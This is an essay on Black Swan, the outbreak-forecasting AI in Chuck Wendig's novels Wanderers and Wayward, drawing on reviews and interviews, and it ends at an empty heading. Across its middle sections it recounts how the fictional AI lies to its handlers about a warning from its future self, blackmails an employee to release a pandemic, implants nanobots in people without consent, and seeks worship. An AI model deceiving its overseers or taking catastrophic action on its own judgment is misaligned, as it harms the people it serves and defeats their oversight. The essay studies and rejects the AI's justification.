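# Black Swan, the predictive AI in Chuck Wendig's novel Wanderers

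## What is Wanderers about, and what was Black Swan built to do?

*Wanderers* is a novel by the American writer Chuck Wendig about a pandemic that brings down the United States and most of the rest of the world. The story centres on Black Swan, an artificial intelligence that a private company built for the US government to give early warning of outbreaks. Del Rey published the book on July 2, 2019, and a sequel, *Wayward*, followed in November 2022. Wendig writes in his blog post *Five Things I Learned Writing Wanderers* that *Wanderers* is 800 pages and about 280,000 words long, and that he had the idea for four years before spending six months writing it.

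*Wanderers* is usually compared to *The Stand*, Stephen King's 1978 novel about the survivors of a plague. Publishers Weekly's review, *Wanderers* (2019), called the comparison inevitable, and Kirkus Reviews (2019) also made it. Wendig himself put King's book first when he listed works whose fans would like his own. Pratt, in *Tim Pratt Reviews Wanderers by Chuck Wendig*, finds the novels similar in structure, since both begin before the disaster and follow a large cast through it and into the aftermath. Because *Wanderers* starts that early, the reader meets Black Swan while there is still a working government for it to advise.

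### The walkers and White Mask

*Wanderers* opens on June 3 at a small dairy farm in Maker's Bell, Pennsylvania. In the first chapter, which is on Random House's page for the novel, Shana Stewart, who is almost eighteen, finds her fifteen-year-old sister Nessie's bed empty. Nessie had stayed up the night before to watch a comet. Shana assumes she has run away, as she did two years earlier after their mother walked out on the family. Then Shana sees her from the window, halfway up the drive, barefoot and in pyjama trousers. Nessie's eyes are open and fixed on nothing. When Shana stands in her path, Nessie's shoulder knocks her aside, and when Shana grabs and shakes her, Nessie pulls free and keeps going.

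Soon a second sleepwalker joins her, and then others. People call them the walkers, and the group the Flock. Pratt writes that they do not eat, rest or tire, that stones and glass do not cut their bare feet, and that they climb over or go around obstacles. Hypodermic needles break on their skin, so doctors cannot take blood samples. Gabino Iglesias, in WFAE's *These 'Wanderers' Are Heading For The End Of The World* (2019), writes that a restrained walker shakes violently, heats up and, if nobody lets go, explodes. A police officer is among those who learn this by restraining one, and people soon stop trying to hold walkers back.

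Relatives and friends, called shepherds, walk or drive alongside the walkers to protect them. Shana is the first. The walkers are slow enough that a shepherd can stop to eat or sleep and still catch up. Brown (2019), in *On the Road Again*, argues that the book's title fits the shepherds better than the walkers, since the walkers have a destination and the shepherds only follow their walker. Wendig meant the title in a similar way, explaining in *So You Wrote About a Pandemic* (2020) that the rest of the country is lost, while the walkers have a purpose.

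The Flock is walking to Ouray, Colorado, though at first nobody awake knows it. Rob Weir, in Off-Center Views' *Wanderers* (2023), describes Ouray as a played-out mining town of fewer than a thousand people. He puts the Flock at 1,024, which would make it larger than the town.

The public thinks the walkers have a new disease, and at first the investigators assume so too. Arav, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), travels with the Flock in search of a cure. Meanwhile, a deadly fungal infection called White Mask is spreading. Wendig modelled it on white-nose syndrome, a disease of bats, and it destroys patients' minds before killing them. Maya Gittelman's review, Bookreporter's *Wanderers*, mentions its long incubation, which makes it hard to catch in time. According to TV Tropes' *Wanderers*, a fan-written guide to the plot, the first person to fall ill is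 a billionaire named Jerry Garlin, who dismisses his symptoms for about four months. Once the infection is loose, it ends civilisation within months. The investigators eventually learn that it was spreading before Nessie left the farm, and they have to work out whether and how it is connected to the walkers.

All this happens in an election year, with President Nora Hunt, a Democrat, running against Ed Creel, a right-wing populist. The reviewer for The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, saw Creel as a barely disguised Donald Trump. Matthew Bird, the pastor of a small church in Indiana, preaches that the walkers are a sign of the End Times. The sermon makes him useful to Ozark Stover, a white supremacist with his own militia, who turns him into a media sensation. Bird later calls the walkers the Devil's Pilgrims, and realizes far too late that Stover means to kill them. Marcy Reyes, a former police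 officer with a severe head injury, finds that her pain eases whenever she is near the Flock, and she concludes that the walkers are angels.

### What the government ordered

Wendig lays out Black Swan's official history in a scene from the novel's third chapter, part of which Gizmodo Australia printed the week the book came out. Benji Ray used to investigate outbreaks for the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service, but the agency fired him for falsifying data. When he returns home to Decatur, Georgia, from Hawaii on June 3, Sadie Emeka is outside his townhouse. She works for Benex-Voyager, the company that built Black Swan. She tells him there may be an outbreak in Pennsylvania, but she cannot say of what, and they argue.

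The novel calls a system like Black Swan a predictive machine intelligence, or PMI. Hunt's predecessor, a Republican named Nolan, commissioned Black Swan. Benji remembers Nolan as surprisingly friendly to science and also to surveillance, a combination that made Benji uneasy once artificial intelligence was involved. The project had no budget line, and part of its money came from the CDC, which was well funded at the time because of an Ebola scare in New York City that Benji had investigated. Benex-Voyager's brief was to detect coming outbreaks and pandemics, as well as zoonotic jumps, in which a disease crosses from animals to people. The project moved faster under Hunt. Two years before the story starts, Benji was assigned to adapt his investigative methods to Black Swan's needs, and he politely told the people in charge to go to hell.

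The name Black Swan is an ironic reference to a theory by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader. He uses "black swan" for events that nobody could have predicted, that shape history more than expected events do, and that people explain afterwards as something they should have seen coming. The image goes back to the Roman poet Juvenal, who used a black swan to stand for something too rare to exist, though black swans do exist. Benex-Voyager took Taleb's theory as a challenge and gave the name to a computer that was supposed to predict such events.

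The case Benji recalls for the machine rests on September 11, 2001. People call the attacks a black swan, but there were signs beforehand that those in power ignored, and Black Swan was supposed to heed such signs. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because part of Taleb's point is about hindsight. After an attack, the relevant signs stand out because everyone knows what they were signs of. The day before, they were mixed in with many other oddities that led nowhere. To prove Taleb wrong, the machine would have to pick out the right signs in advance, which takes more than a promise to pay attention.

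Most forecasting starts from a fixed model, so it can only find what its makers thought to include. Benji's example is that no one could forecast a snowstorm without knowing that snowstorms exist. Black Swan instead searches very large amounts of data for whatever is improbable or even theoretically impossible, and bases its predictions on that. The people who explained it to Benji described this as going outside known decision theory. But decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions, and the method he describes sounds more like anomaly detection, the search for data points that do not fit the usual pattern. His summary leaves out the hard part, which is how the machine identifies the oddities that matter.

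Black Swan also needs deep access to every system connected to the internet, a requirement Benji mentions almost in passing. Its method requires this access because nobody can say beforehand what it is looking for, and so nobody can rule out any records as irrelevant. An ordinary flu forecaster could work with just clinic reports and pharmacy sales, so an official could refuse it everything else.

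Sadie says that machine intelligence is imperfect, as people are, and that her team spent a year just teaching Black Swan to examine information and find patterns. It had to repeat what it had learned, then produce new variations, including song titles, names for paint colours and poems. The early poems were lunacy, but some later ones read like bad poetry by a human, which she counts as progress.

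### A smart tool

The public doesn't know Black Swan exists, and Benji has been out of the CDC for a year, so Sadie has to tell him what it has done since he left. She starts with measles vaccination rates, which had dipped in some places because parents believed misinformation. Black Swan detected the drop, which people had missed, in time for the authorities to anticipate an outbreak across several states that could have devastated the West Coast. Outside medicine, she credits it with helping to stop a bridge collapse in Philadelphia and an Iranian computer virus that would have held bank records to ransom. She says it also helped catch a terror cell in Oregon, hackers targeting the power grid, and a Russian spy inside a private military contractor called Blackheart.

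The list is hard to verify, because a prevented disaster leaves little to examine and the person vouching for these works for the company that sells the machine. One item has some outside support. Six months earlier, Benji had read that the CDC caught a potential listeria outbreak at a Colorado dairy before it had properly begun. He had wondered where the tip came from, because in his experience nobody catches outbreaks that early. When he asks Sadie whether it came from Black Swan, she says it did, and he is shaken enough to think that people like him may be replaceable after all.

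The list also shows how far Black Swan's job has grown. Nolan's government ordered a system for spotting disease, and within a few years it is doing counter-espionage. No one in the scene remarks on this. It is hard to see what would have prevented it, because a machine that searches all data for anything improbable will find spies as readily as disease outbreaks.

Benji has two objections. He is happy for a computer to recommend products or videos, but he thinks tracking outbreaks needs a human touch. Sadie replies that it gets one, because humans evaluate the predictions. Her smile slips for a moment, and Benji sees that his distrust has hurt her and wonders what her stake in the machine is. (Weir calls her its inventor, which would explain her stake; Brown calls her its handler.) His second objection, which seems to bother him more, is that he will not serve a machine. Sadie interrupts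 to say that she does not serve it either, and that it is not God but "a smart tool" that people have to wield. She says people are needed both to train the system and to interpret its output.

That would be a real safeguard if the people interpreting a prediction could check it against something other than the machine. They can with listeria, because an inspector can take samples at the dairy. In Pennsylvania they have no comparable check. When Sadie says "we" suspect an outbreak, Benji asks whether she means herself and the CDC, and she says she means herself and Black Swan. She cannot name a pathogen and is not certain there is one. The timing is also strange, because Nessie walked off the farm only that morning, and by the afternoon the system has already raised the alarm and a Benex-Voyager employee is in Georgia.

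Benji asks Sadie why she has come to him. Anybody at the CDC would tell her not to trust him, and he knows its deputy director well enough to be sure that she hasn't changed her mind. Sadie agrees that the agency didn't send her. She came because Black Swan pointed her to Benji and wants him. She has just told him that the machine is useless without people to interpret it, but nothing in the arrangement she has been defending explains why it would go beyond forecasting and choose its own interpreter.

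## What does Black Swan do in secret, and does its justification hold?

When Sadie turns up at Benji's townhouse, Black Swan has been running its own project for about two years, and she knows only part of it. The reader learns the rest in stages, and each stage overturns an explanation the characters had accepted.

### A message from the future

Benji's first good clue is what the walkers have in common. According to the Brodacious Book Club, a podcast that retold the whole plot in a 2020 episode, he finds that they are unusually healthy and intelligent, and that none of them is very young or very old. Diseases don't usually affect only people with these traits. From the data he comes to suspect nanobots, microscopic machines inside the walkers' bodies.

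Black Swan hints to him that something bigger is going on, and he confronts Sadie. About halfway through the book, she admits what she has been holding back. Black Swan has told her that its own future self sent it a warning: the fungus that killed Jerry Garlin will cause a mass extinction. Black Swan has therefore put nanobots into chosen people, because the nanobots keep the infection out. So the walkers were never ill. They are a minimum viable population, the smallest group from which a species can be expected to survive. The Flock's 1,024 members are a sensible number for that, since a rule of thumb in conservation biology asks for about 500 breeding adults to preserve enough genetic variety in the long run. (It is also two to the tenth power, which may be Wendig's joke about who did the counting.)

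Nessie is in the Flock partly because of her mother. Before leaving home, her mother was suicidal and called what she thought was a crisis line. Someone on the line screened her and offered her an experimental treatment. She agreed, and people came and took her away. Recaptains' plot summary, *Wanderers by Chuck Wendig*, identifies Nessie's mother as one of the Twelve, Black Swan's test subjects. Just before the walking began, Nessie received a package from her mother containing a test tube that presumably held the nanobots.

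Erin Rockfort, one of the podcast's hosts, asked why Black Swan doesn't stop the disease if it can send its past self a message warning about it. This is a good question because the government paid for Black Swan to stop outbreaks, and after the listeria tip, it should easily have been able to warn about infected bats. Rockfort blamed the usual trouble with time-travel plots until the ending made her think Wendig had misled her on purpose.

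### Asleep in Ouray

Stover's gunmen attack the Flock on the road and kill almost a hundred walkers, whose skin stops needles but not bullets. The nanobots then leave the dead and enter some of the shepherds, including Shana, turning them into walkers. Black Swan has in effect been keeping the shepherds as replacements, and it doesn't ask for their consent either.

Shana's mind wakes up in a simulation of Ouray, where the other walkers have been living all along. Black Swan uses it to prepare them for the real town. They have already picked out houses, and some are dating people they have never met in person. Shana's mother is there too, connected through a machine in the laboratory. Time passes strangely in the simulation. According to TV Tropes, Nessie seems to have come to terms with their father's death in the attack when Shana has barely begun to grieve. Shana, who is pregnant by Arav,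 asks Black Swan whether her baby will be all right, but it doesn't know. She distrusts it from the start and begins to investigate.

When the Flock reaches the real Ouray, the walkers split up, go straight to the houses they chose in the simulation and start to hibernate. Stover's militia is close behind. Benji asks Black Swan to get the walkers up and move them somewhere safer, but it refuses, saying they need their energy for the next five years. Rockfort was unimpressed by that answer, as was a reader called Ben, who commented under Elitist Book Reviews' *Review: Wanderers* (2019) that the walkers had just covered several thousand miles and could surely manage another dozen. That is a fair complaint about the plot. Within the story, the refusal also counts against Black Swan as a guardian, because the militia then shoots a number of walkers in their sleep.

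In the battle at Ouray, Black Swan uses the walkers' explosions as a weapon, though until then they could pass for an ugly side effect of protecting the walkers. Inside the simulation, Shana sees people around her vanish. Black Swan lets her through a door into its inner part, and from there she reaches Arav, whose mind White Mask has almost destroyed. He takes in the nanobots that the dead walkers have released, walks towards Stover's men and lets the machines pass into them. The men explode, as restrained walkers do, and Arav dies with them. Stover escapes the nanobots, but Pete Corley, a rock star who had joined the shepherds, runs him over in an RV, and Matthew Bird then shoots him.

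### What Shana learns

Shana is the last of the walkers to wake, five years later. Humanity has survived. About one person in a hundred, including Marcy and Matthew, carries White Mask without ever developing symptoms, and pockets of survivors remain elsewhere, one of them led by Ed Creel. Sadie is dead. Benji caught the disease but lived because an antifungal drug held it back until it ran its course. His colleagues had secretly given up their own doses for him.

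After her time inside Black Swan, Shana can still communicate with it, and she learns that it started the pandemic itself. It did so to prevent a climate catastrophe.

Former walkers have founded a church to worship Black Swan, although Sadie had once assured Benji that the machine was not God. Black Swan also denies being a god, but according to TV Tropes it has implanted itself in Shana's unborn child, and it tells her that the congregation will worship her and the child too. Shana refuses to go to the church. Nessie promises that Shana will change her mind, and the podcast's hosts could not tell whether Nessie had been converted or taken over. The hosts also thought the baby had already been born, but Shana is still pregnant in the recap of the story in Kirkus Reviews' review of *Wayward*. Since she conceived before she fell asleep, the nanobots must have nearly stopped the pregnancy for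 five years.

### How White Mask got out

Accounts of the last revelation differ. In some summaries, Black Swan creates the disease. Recaptains describes it as engineering the outbreak, which it could have done with an existing fungus. TV Tropes gives the most specific version, in which Black Swan blackmails an unwitting employee of a bioweapons facility into releasing White Mask. If that is right, the fungus probably came from the facility, and "created" is imprecise. The difference matters little to the question of blame, since Black Swan causes the pandemic in all these accounts.

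The blackmail also explains a news item at the head of the third chapter, before Benji comes home from Hawaii. In the text Gizmodo Australia printed, police in Cedar Fort, Utah, find Brandon Sharpe, 31, and his parents shot dead. "Get out of my computer" and "White Mask is coming" are written on the wall in his mother's blood. Police also find child pornography on a hard drive of Sharpe's.

After the ending, this seemingly random horror looks like the blackmail from the victim's side. Sharpe believed that something was in his computer, he had material there, possibly planted, that could ruin him, and he knew the name of a disease that no doctor had yet identified. Cedar Fort is also in the same part of Utah as Dugway Proving Ground, where the US Army tests defences against biological weapons. Identifying Sharpe as the employee is a strong inference, but still an inference, because the item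 leaves out where he worked and TV Tropes does not name the employee. The word "unwitting" also needs some care, because although Sharpe may not have known who was blackmailing him or what he was releasing, he knew that something terrible was coming by the time he wrote on the wall.

Wendig hints at the motive even earlier. In a short scene before the first chapter, the woman who discovers the comet suddenly comes to believe that the world has too many people.

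The events must have happened in this order. Black Swan concludes that environmental collapse will wipe out humanity. It acquires test subjects, among them Nessie's mother, and develops the nanobots. At some point it blackmails the employee, and White Mask begins to spread. It warns Sadie about the disease, says the warning came from the future, and offers the nanobots as the way to save a few people. Nessie gets her test tube and walks off the farm on June 3. Sadie can be in Georgia that same afternoon with news of a possible outbreak because Black Swan knew in advance that Nessie would walk. Benji then spends months using Black Swan to try to understand the walkers and White Mask, both of which it caused.

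The message from the future was a lie. It gave Black Swan an answer for anyone who asked how it knew about White Mask before the first patient's body turned up. It also made the nanobots look like a rescue.

Black Swan also lied about the climate, though accounts differ on how. According to TV Tropes, it falsely claimed that global warming had unearthed the fungus, when warming was only its reason for releasing the disease. Recaptains writes instead that Black Swan lied about its future self experiencing climate change. Both may be true, but the second lie would do more to undermine its justification. Black Swan could lie about the fungus's origin and still have the same motive for releasing it. But if its future self never saw the climate collapse, that motive rests on an ordinary forecast that Black Swan presented as an eyewitness report. Rockfort ended up wondering whether the future self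 had ever existed, or whether Black Swan had simply looked at global warming in the present and decided to wipe people out.

### The case for a remnant

Black Swan's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If nothing changes, environmental collapse will drive humanity extinct.
2. A sudden collapse of civilisation would prevent that, and a chosen group could live through it.
3. Nothing less drastic would work.
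4. The survival of some people is better than the survival of none, even if nearly everyone alive has to die for it.

Therefore Black Swan should cause the collapse and protect the group.

The third step, that there is no other way to save humanity, usually goes unstated. Kirkus Reviews opened its review of *Wanderers* by asking, "What if the only way to save humanity was to lose almost everyone?" The question is hard as worded, but the word "only" assumes the step Black Swan would have the most trouble proving.

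The argument has some merit. If the forecast is true, White Mask saved the human species from imminent extinction. TV Tropes grants Black Swan this, provided its claims about the future are accurate. The plan would also require secrecy, since no government would have agreed to it. The planet does recover afterward. In the first chapter of the sequel, *Wayward*, which Gizmodo published before the book's release, Benji has spent five years in Ouray watching the black swift, a bird that had been declining because people were cutting down the Amazon rainforest where it winters. Its numbers at least doubled in the third year, and by the fifth the birds are everywhere. They eat the beetles that were killing the local spruces and firs, so the forest is doing better too. Benji loves the quiet and feels sick about loving it. He thinks the world is better off without people, but also that the people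 who died did not deserve to.

But the swifts are evidence only that fewer people means more swifts, not that people were about to die out. The only evidence for that is Black Swan's own forecast. Black Swan has a good record as a forecaster, but it never gave anyone a chance to test its forecast of extinction as inspectors could test the listeria tip. Its most impressive prediction, White Mask, shouldn't count towards that record because Black Swan arranged the pandemic itself.

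Even then, Black Swan told people that White Mask would end the species, but some people survived. If this was a mistake, Black Swan misjudged a disease that it had picked out itself, which ought to be far easier to forecast than the climate and everything people might do about it. If it knew that some people would live, then humanity didn't need the Flock to survive, and Black Swan wanted the Flock for some other reason. The church suggests that this reason was worship. A machine that only wanted to preserve humanity could have stopped once the walkers were awake, and would have had no use for worshippers or for Shana's baby.

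The numbers also weaken the second step. The world had about 7.8 billion people in 2020, so one per cent would be 78 million symptom-free carriers, or about 76,000 for every member of the Flock. Many of them would have died of hunger or violence, but even if only one in a thousand survived, they would outnumber the Flock by about 75 to one. In Ouray, Benji, Marcy, Matthew and the local man Dove all survive White Mask without Black Swan's protection. The plan also made the Flock easy to attack by gathering it first on a public road and then in one small town.

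As for the third step, Black Swan still had other options. It could get into almost any computer, and the US government listened to it. Yet it told its handlers about a fungus rather than about the climate. If it was willing to blackmail people, it could have blackmailed the owners of coal plants, which would still have been wrong but would have killed far fewer people. Benji also recovered because an existing drug kept him alive, so even with White Mask spreading, an honest warning and a stockpile of the drug might have saved many others.

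Even if the first three steps were sound, the fourth would still need substantial justification. Unless the environmental collapse was very close, most people alive in 2020 had years or decades ahead of them, and White Mask took those away. The people who gain are mostly those who will be born later, to the survivors. Someone could hold that so many future lives outweigh the present ones, but they would still have to explain why this permits killing billions of people, which most of us think is worse than failing to save them.

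Nobody gave Black Swan permission for any of it. The walkers didn't volunteer, and neither did the shepherds who took over from the dead. Nessie's mother agreed to a treatment while she was suicidal, without knowing what it was for. Arav comes closest to a volunteer, but he was in the last stages of dementia. Black Swan also decided who was worth keeping and left out the old. In *Wanderers by Chuck Wendig*, a review on the book site StoryGraph, the reader luckykosmos hated the ending and couldn't decide whether it came from an "ecofascist angle, or a poorly optimized artificial intelligence". Ecofascism is roughly the belief that protecting nature justifies tyranny or mass death. The term fairly describes what Black Swan did, even if Wendig gives the idea to the villain.

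Stover's white supremacists were wrong to insist that there was something bad about the walkers, though Rockfort finished the book worried that they might have been right. There was a plot, but the walkers were among its victims, and shooting them did nothing to stop White Mask.

### Benji and Longacre

Benji has done something similar on a much smaller scale. At Longacre, a large pork producer with filthy conditions, he foresaw a disease that others did not believe was coming, and falsified data to make them act. When the truth came out, the disease became harder to deal with. By the time Sadie finds him, he thinks the CDC was right to fire him, and he tells her that he was a liability who damaged the agency's reputation.

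Benji's disgrace was not in the first version of the novel. Wendig writes that Benji originally came across as too competent and too good, more a mouthpiece than a person. Making him a disgraced scientist fixed that and also affected other parts of the plot, "complicating the entire moral dimension of the thing." Wendig doesn't mention Black Swan there, but Benji resembles it. Both are sure that a disaster is coming, think that people will not act on the truth, and lie to them for their own good. This may even be why Black Swan wanted Benji in particular, since a man who once faked evidence to prevent an epidemic might be slower than most to condemn a machine for keeping secrets about one.

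The comparison does little to justify Black Swan's lie. Benji lied to prevent an outbreak, while Black Swan lied to cover up one it had started. Other people could also check Benji's data, discover his lie, and take away his job. He accepted their verdict and came to doubt that he had done the right thing.

No one is in a position to do the same to Black Swan. Shana knows what it did, but she keeps quiet because she believes the others will hate her and her child if she tells them. When *Wayward* begins, on September 1, 2025, Benji still believes that Black Swan learned from its future self that the end of the world was coming and created the Flock to prepare for it.

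## How do the sequel and Wendig's own remarks change the picture?

Benji eventually learns White Mask's real origins, which stun him, according to the Publishers Weekly review on Iowa City Public Library's *Wayward* page. The discovery must also spoil his guilty pleasure in the quiet of Ouray, where, in the chapter Gizmodo printed, he enjoys a world without gunfire, leaf blowers or junk mail. The returning birds were some consolation while he believed nobody had chosen the disaster, but he now knows that Black Swan released the disease and killed billions of people to get that result.

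### The second plan

Shana's pregnancy, which barely advanced during five years of sleep, now advances much too fast, presumably because Black Swan is in the child. Alex Brown writes in *A Cathartic SF Thriller* (2022) that the machine needs the baby for its new plan to fix what didn't work the last time.

Brown doesn't specify what had failed. The walkers are awake, the fungus is retreating, and the town has solar cars, so the second plan is further evidence that Black Swan wanted more than survivors.

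Shana has a son, Charlie, and refuses to hand him over. Skip, a reader on Goodreads, writes that the town ostracises her for this and that her sister Nessie becomes a surrogate, presumably a replacement mother. Kirkus Reviews says Black Swan kidnapped Charlie. Both accounts can be right if the machine took him through people who believed he belonged to it. Another Goodreads reader, Janet, found that the Flock behave more like cult members than ordinary people, and seem to know what is supposed to happen to Shana but won't tell her.

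Shana and Benji set off for the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta because Black Swan was created there and they hope to find a way to stop it. (In *Wanderers*, Benex-Voyager built it, partly with CDC money, so the company may have done the work at the CDC.) On the way they pick up Pete Corley, who has been delivering Willie Nelson's guitar to the Rock & Roll Hall of Fame. Ed Creel, who has escaped from a luxury bunker in Kansas with a woman named Anna, is also heading for Atlanta. He and Anna want whatever lies under the CDC, so he gathers what remains of his army to take it.

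### How it ends for Black Swan

A reader called bsmith27 describes the ending step by step on The StoryGraph's *Wayward* page. The account warrants some caution because bsmith27 had not read *Wanderers* and admits finding the decisive step confusing.

In this account, Shana and Benji learn at the CDC that Anna's mother created Black Swan and tested it on Shana's mother, one of the Twelve. Anna carries a different version, which is the way to kill the first. It also seems to explain why Creel, after drinking something, can turn his hand into a drill, but only while he stays near Anna. Shana has been kind to Anna, who suffered at Creel's hands. When Shana is badly hurt in the fighting with Creel's men, Anna gives her the second AI, which heals her.

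In Colorado, meanwhile, Black Swan has sped up Charlie's growth, and Nessie is barely holding out against the AI. Her resistance suggests that she was taken over at the end of *Wanderers* rather than willingly converted. Marcy's headaches are back, which suggests that Black Swan could withdraw the relief it gave her. A cyborg wolf has attacked Matthew Bird, the pastor, and he is turning into part of the AI.

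Shana returns and tricks Black Swan into thinking that its whole program is inside Matthew. Afterwards she, Charlie and Nessie live happily in a small town, while Benji goes back to a woman he met on the road. bsmith27 leaves out what becomes of Matthew and doesn't quite say that Black Swan is dead. The likeliest reading is that Black Swan can die with Matthew because it believes it exists only in his body. The titles of the book's last two parts, "Antivirus" and "The failsafe", fit a story in which a second copy destroys the first. If so, Black Swan is defeated in *Wayward* by deception, which it used to get its way in *Wanderers* when it lied about where its knowledge came from.

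Michael Hicks, a novelist who reviewed the book on Goodreads, thought the ending left room for a third volume. In *Out This Week*, his August 2023 paperback announcement, Wendig wrote that he didn't expect to write one, though he might write a novella set afterwards.

The part about Anna's mother affects who is to blame. In *Wanderers*, the Twelve appear to be test subjects whom Black Swan found and used without its owners' knowledge. If Anna's mother, a human scientist, tested the machine on them, then at least one of its crimes began as an experiment by its makers. Brown's review also emphasizes the makers' role, treating Black Swan as the sum of the people who built it. But none of these accounts traces the pandemic to an order from Anna's mother or anybody else.

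### Did the machine change?

In his paperback announcement, Wendig writes that the Black Swan of the sequel "has grown strange in its proximity to humanity" and that its designs for people's future get darker by the day. Booklist's reviewer, whose review is also on the Iowa City Public Library page, finds it increasingly unhinged. In *WAYWARD by Chuck Wendig*, a review for the British Fantasy Society, Frame writes that the computer becomes more like a human and cannot deal with its new emotions, an outcome he thought fairly mundane.

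This gives Black Swan a partial defence that *Wanderers* alone does not. Perhaps it sincerely set out to save a remnant of humanity, and came to want worship only after years connected to a thousand human minds. By the end of *Wanderers*, when it has already put itself into Shana's child and promised her a congregation, the Flock has been asleep in its simulation for five years, so the change could have happened by then.

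The defence only covers Black Swan's later motives, though. In *Wanderers*, it released White Mask before it had a Flock to be close to, so the trouble started before the computer began to feel, even if *Wayward* can leave a reader thinking otherwise.

Wendig's summary is not a reliable account of White Mask. He mentions "a (ahem, oops) global pandemic" and, separately, an AI that sent the sleepwalkers to Ouray so that they could survive it. That was Black Swan's own cover story, and Wendig was presumably protecting the twist for new readers. The publisher's blurb hints at the twist by calling Black Swan the AI "who imagined the apocalypse."

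Chapter 15 of *Wayward* opens with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Alan, another reader on Goodreads, copied out the quotation, in which Yudkowsky says that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. This suits the plot well. Sadie thought she understood Black Swan when she called it a smart tool, and Benji still thinks he understands it at the start of the sequel. The former walkers, who have lived inside it, are the most certain that they understand it.

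### A robot made of anxieties

In *What's Science Fiction is Prologue* (2023), an interview for the Union of Concerned Scientists' podcast, Jess Phoenix asked Wendig whether he had been trying to forecast anything. He said no, and that science fiction writers are almost always writing about the present. He had many worries and, being "both greedy and lazy", mashed them together into one book. He compared the result to Voltron, the cartoon robot formed when several smaller machines join. He used the same image in Writer's Digest's *The WD Interview* (2023), adding that those anxieties could have filled about ten books.

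So AI was one ingredient among many, and it is hard to tell how large a one. In the Writer's Digest interview, Wendig says AI is "freaking me out right now", but he also lists politics, cruelty at local school boards and fungal diseases among the things that frighten him. Phoenix ends every interview by asking her guest, "why are you concerned?" Wendig didn't mention AI in his answer. He named climate change as the giant worry and then talked mostly about antibiotics, which are losing their effect while companies see too little money in finding new ones. He also told her that he hadn't expected the current wave of AI when he wrote the books, and *Wayward* came out fifteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

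In that interview, Wendig sees AI as double-edged, like nuclear power or a knife, which can cut bread for friends or stab them and take their bread. He would like it to do what human minds can't, such as find trends across an entire network of health data. He would also like it to keep his Roomba from tracking dog mess across the carpet and to tell him when the milk is running out, but he doesn't want it to write his books.

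Wendig's comparison with a knife fits household gadgets better than it fits his novel. Whether a knife does good or harm depends on the person holding it. Sadie defended Black Swan in the same way, but her defence failed because the machine had its own plans and chose the people around it. The health-data example is odder still, because Wendig's favourite use for AI, searching health data for trends that people miss, is what the government ordered Black Swan to do, and it ends the world in *Wanderers*. A system can read hospital records without Black Swan's access to everything else, so the example doesn't contradict the novel, but it does suggest that he never meant the book as a case against disease forecasting.

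He also told Phoenix that he tries hard not to write stories in which science is simply bad, because that attitude leads people to believe that vaccines are full of tiny robots. He then admitted that he had himself written about tiny robots that might kill us, just "not in vaccines." This is a real difficulty, because a secret, government-funded machine that starts a plague and puts robots into people is very close to what a conspiracy theorist would expect. Wendig responds that the hope in the books comes from the scientists and others who bring their skills to the disaster.

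Wendig said he meant *Wayward* to counter the fantasy of surviving alone in a bunker, because communities usually come together in a crisis. If he is right, that also weakens Black Swan's claim that nothing short of collapse could have saved humanity, but only somewhat, because people who rally after a flood may still do little about a climate that changes over decades.

### BlueDot

Wendig was unsettled by the resemblance between Black Swan and BlueDot, a real algorithm that he told Phoenix had "pegged" COVID-19 about a week early. He found the names too close, since each combines a colour and a short noun. He jokingly apologised for perhaps having unleashed the pandemic.

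BlueDot, a Toronto company, uses software that scans news reports and official notices in many languages for signs of disease. On December 31, 2019, it warned its clients about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The World Health Organization published its first outbreak notice on January 5, and the American CDC issued a travel notice the next day. Wendig's "about a week" is roughly right by those dates.

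The lead is shorter when measured against other sources. Wuhan's health authority announced the cases on December 31, and ProMED, an email service moderated by human experts, had circulated a query about them the night before. That fits Benji's view that tracking outbreaks needs a human touch.

BlueDot detected reports of people in Wuhan who were already ill, so it did not predict the pandemic in the way people credit Black Swan with predicting White Mask. Its counterpart in the novel is the listeria tip from the Colorado dairy.

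### Typhon

Wendig had written a hostile AI before. In *Zer0es* (2015), five hackers fight an AI called Typhon. He based it partly on earlier fictional machines such as HAL and gave it what he calls "wet-wired" origins, involving human brains. That year, in *The Mary Sue Interview*, Lachenal asked him about an open letter on the dangers of AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed. He said he completely understood their concern, and that true artificial intelligence should have us "shivering in our undies." He also thought people could be a danger to AI, and said the AI in the film *Ex Machina* should learn to be afraid of us.

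When asked whether Typhon was realistic, Wendig said that it wasn't entirely, but that the thought of an AI protecting the country terrified him. He asked how far it would go to keep people safe, and "What utilitarian algorithms would govern its actions?" Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, and critics have long objected that it would permit killing some people to save more.

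His answer nearly describes Black Swan, though he gave it four years before *Wanderers* came out, and he may already have had the novel in mind. It is also better evidence of what he feared in such a machine than anything he said in 2023, when he was discussing a finished book with people who mostly wanted to know how he had foreseen COVID-19. He did tell Lachenal that he doesn't care for lessons in fiction and leaves readers to work out the themes.

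### Generative AI

Since then Wendig has become a vocal opponent of generative AI, which produces text or images after training on enormous amounts of existing work. He signed Lit Hub's *Against AI*, an open letter from writers to publishers. Veltman (2025) reported for NPR in *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* that more than 70 authors released the letter in late June 2025.

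That December, he set out his reasons at length in *my open letter to that open letter about ai in writing* (2025), a post on his blog, terribleminds. He argues that AI companies took writers' work without permission, and that their systems use up water and electricity and replace people who would do the job better. The systems also produce false information. Google's AI results had credited him with cats he doesn't own and stated that he had cancer. He responds to the claim that writers must adapt by repeating three times that AI is not inevitable.

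Almost none of this is about a machine like Black Swan. Wendig complains that chatbots are unreliable and know nothing, whereas Black Swan is dangerous because it knows so much and can act on it. In August 2026 the Horror Writers Association sent its members an essay defending writers who use AI. Wendig replied, in a terribleminds post that appears below *I Return From Tour, Weary Yet Invigorated*, that AI that finds cancer is different from the AI that stole his work. He had told Phoenix something close to that about health data three years earlier, so his anger at generative AI doesn't seem to have turned him against other kinds of AI.

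In his terribleminds post of December 2025, Wendig points out that nobody is accountable when AI fails, as a person would be. He was talking about audiobooks and translations, but the people of Ouray have the same problem with Black Swan on a far larger scale.

Another argument in that post conflicts with the premise of his earlier novel. He objects to publishers using AI to choose books because it "can only examine the past", and so would reject anything really new. By that reasoning, Benex-Voyager should have failed, because it built Black Swan on the belief that a machine could find an unprecedented event by searching old data.

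## Do reviewers read the novel as a story about AI risk?

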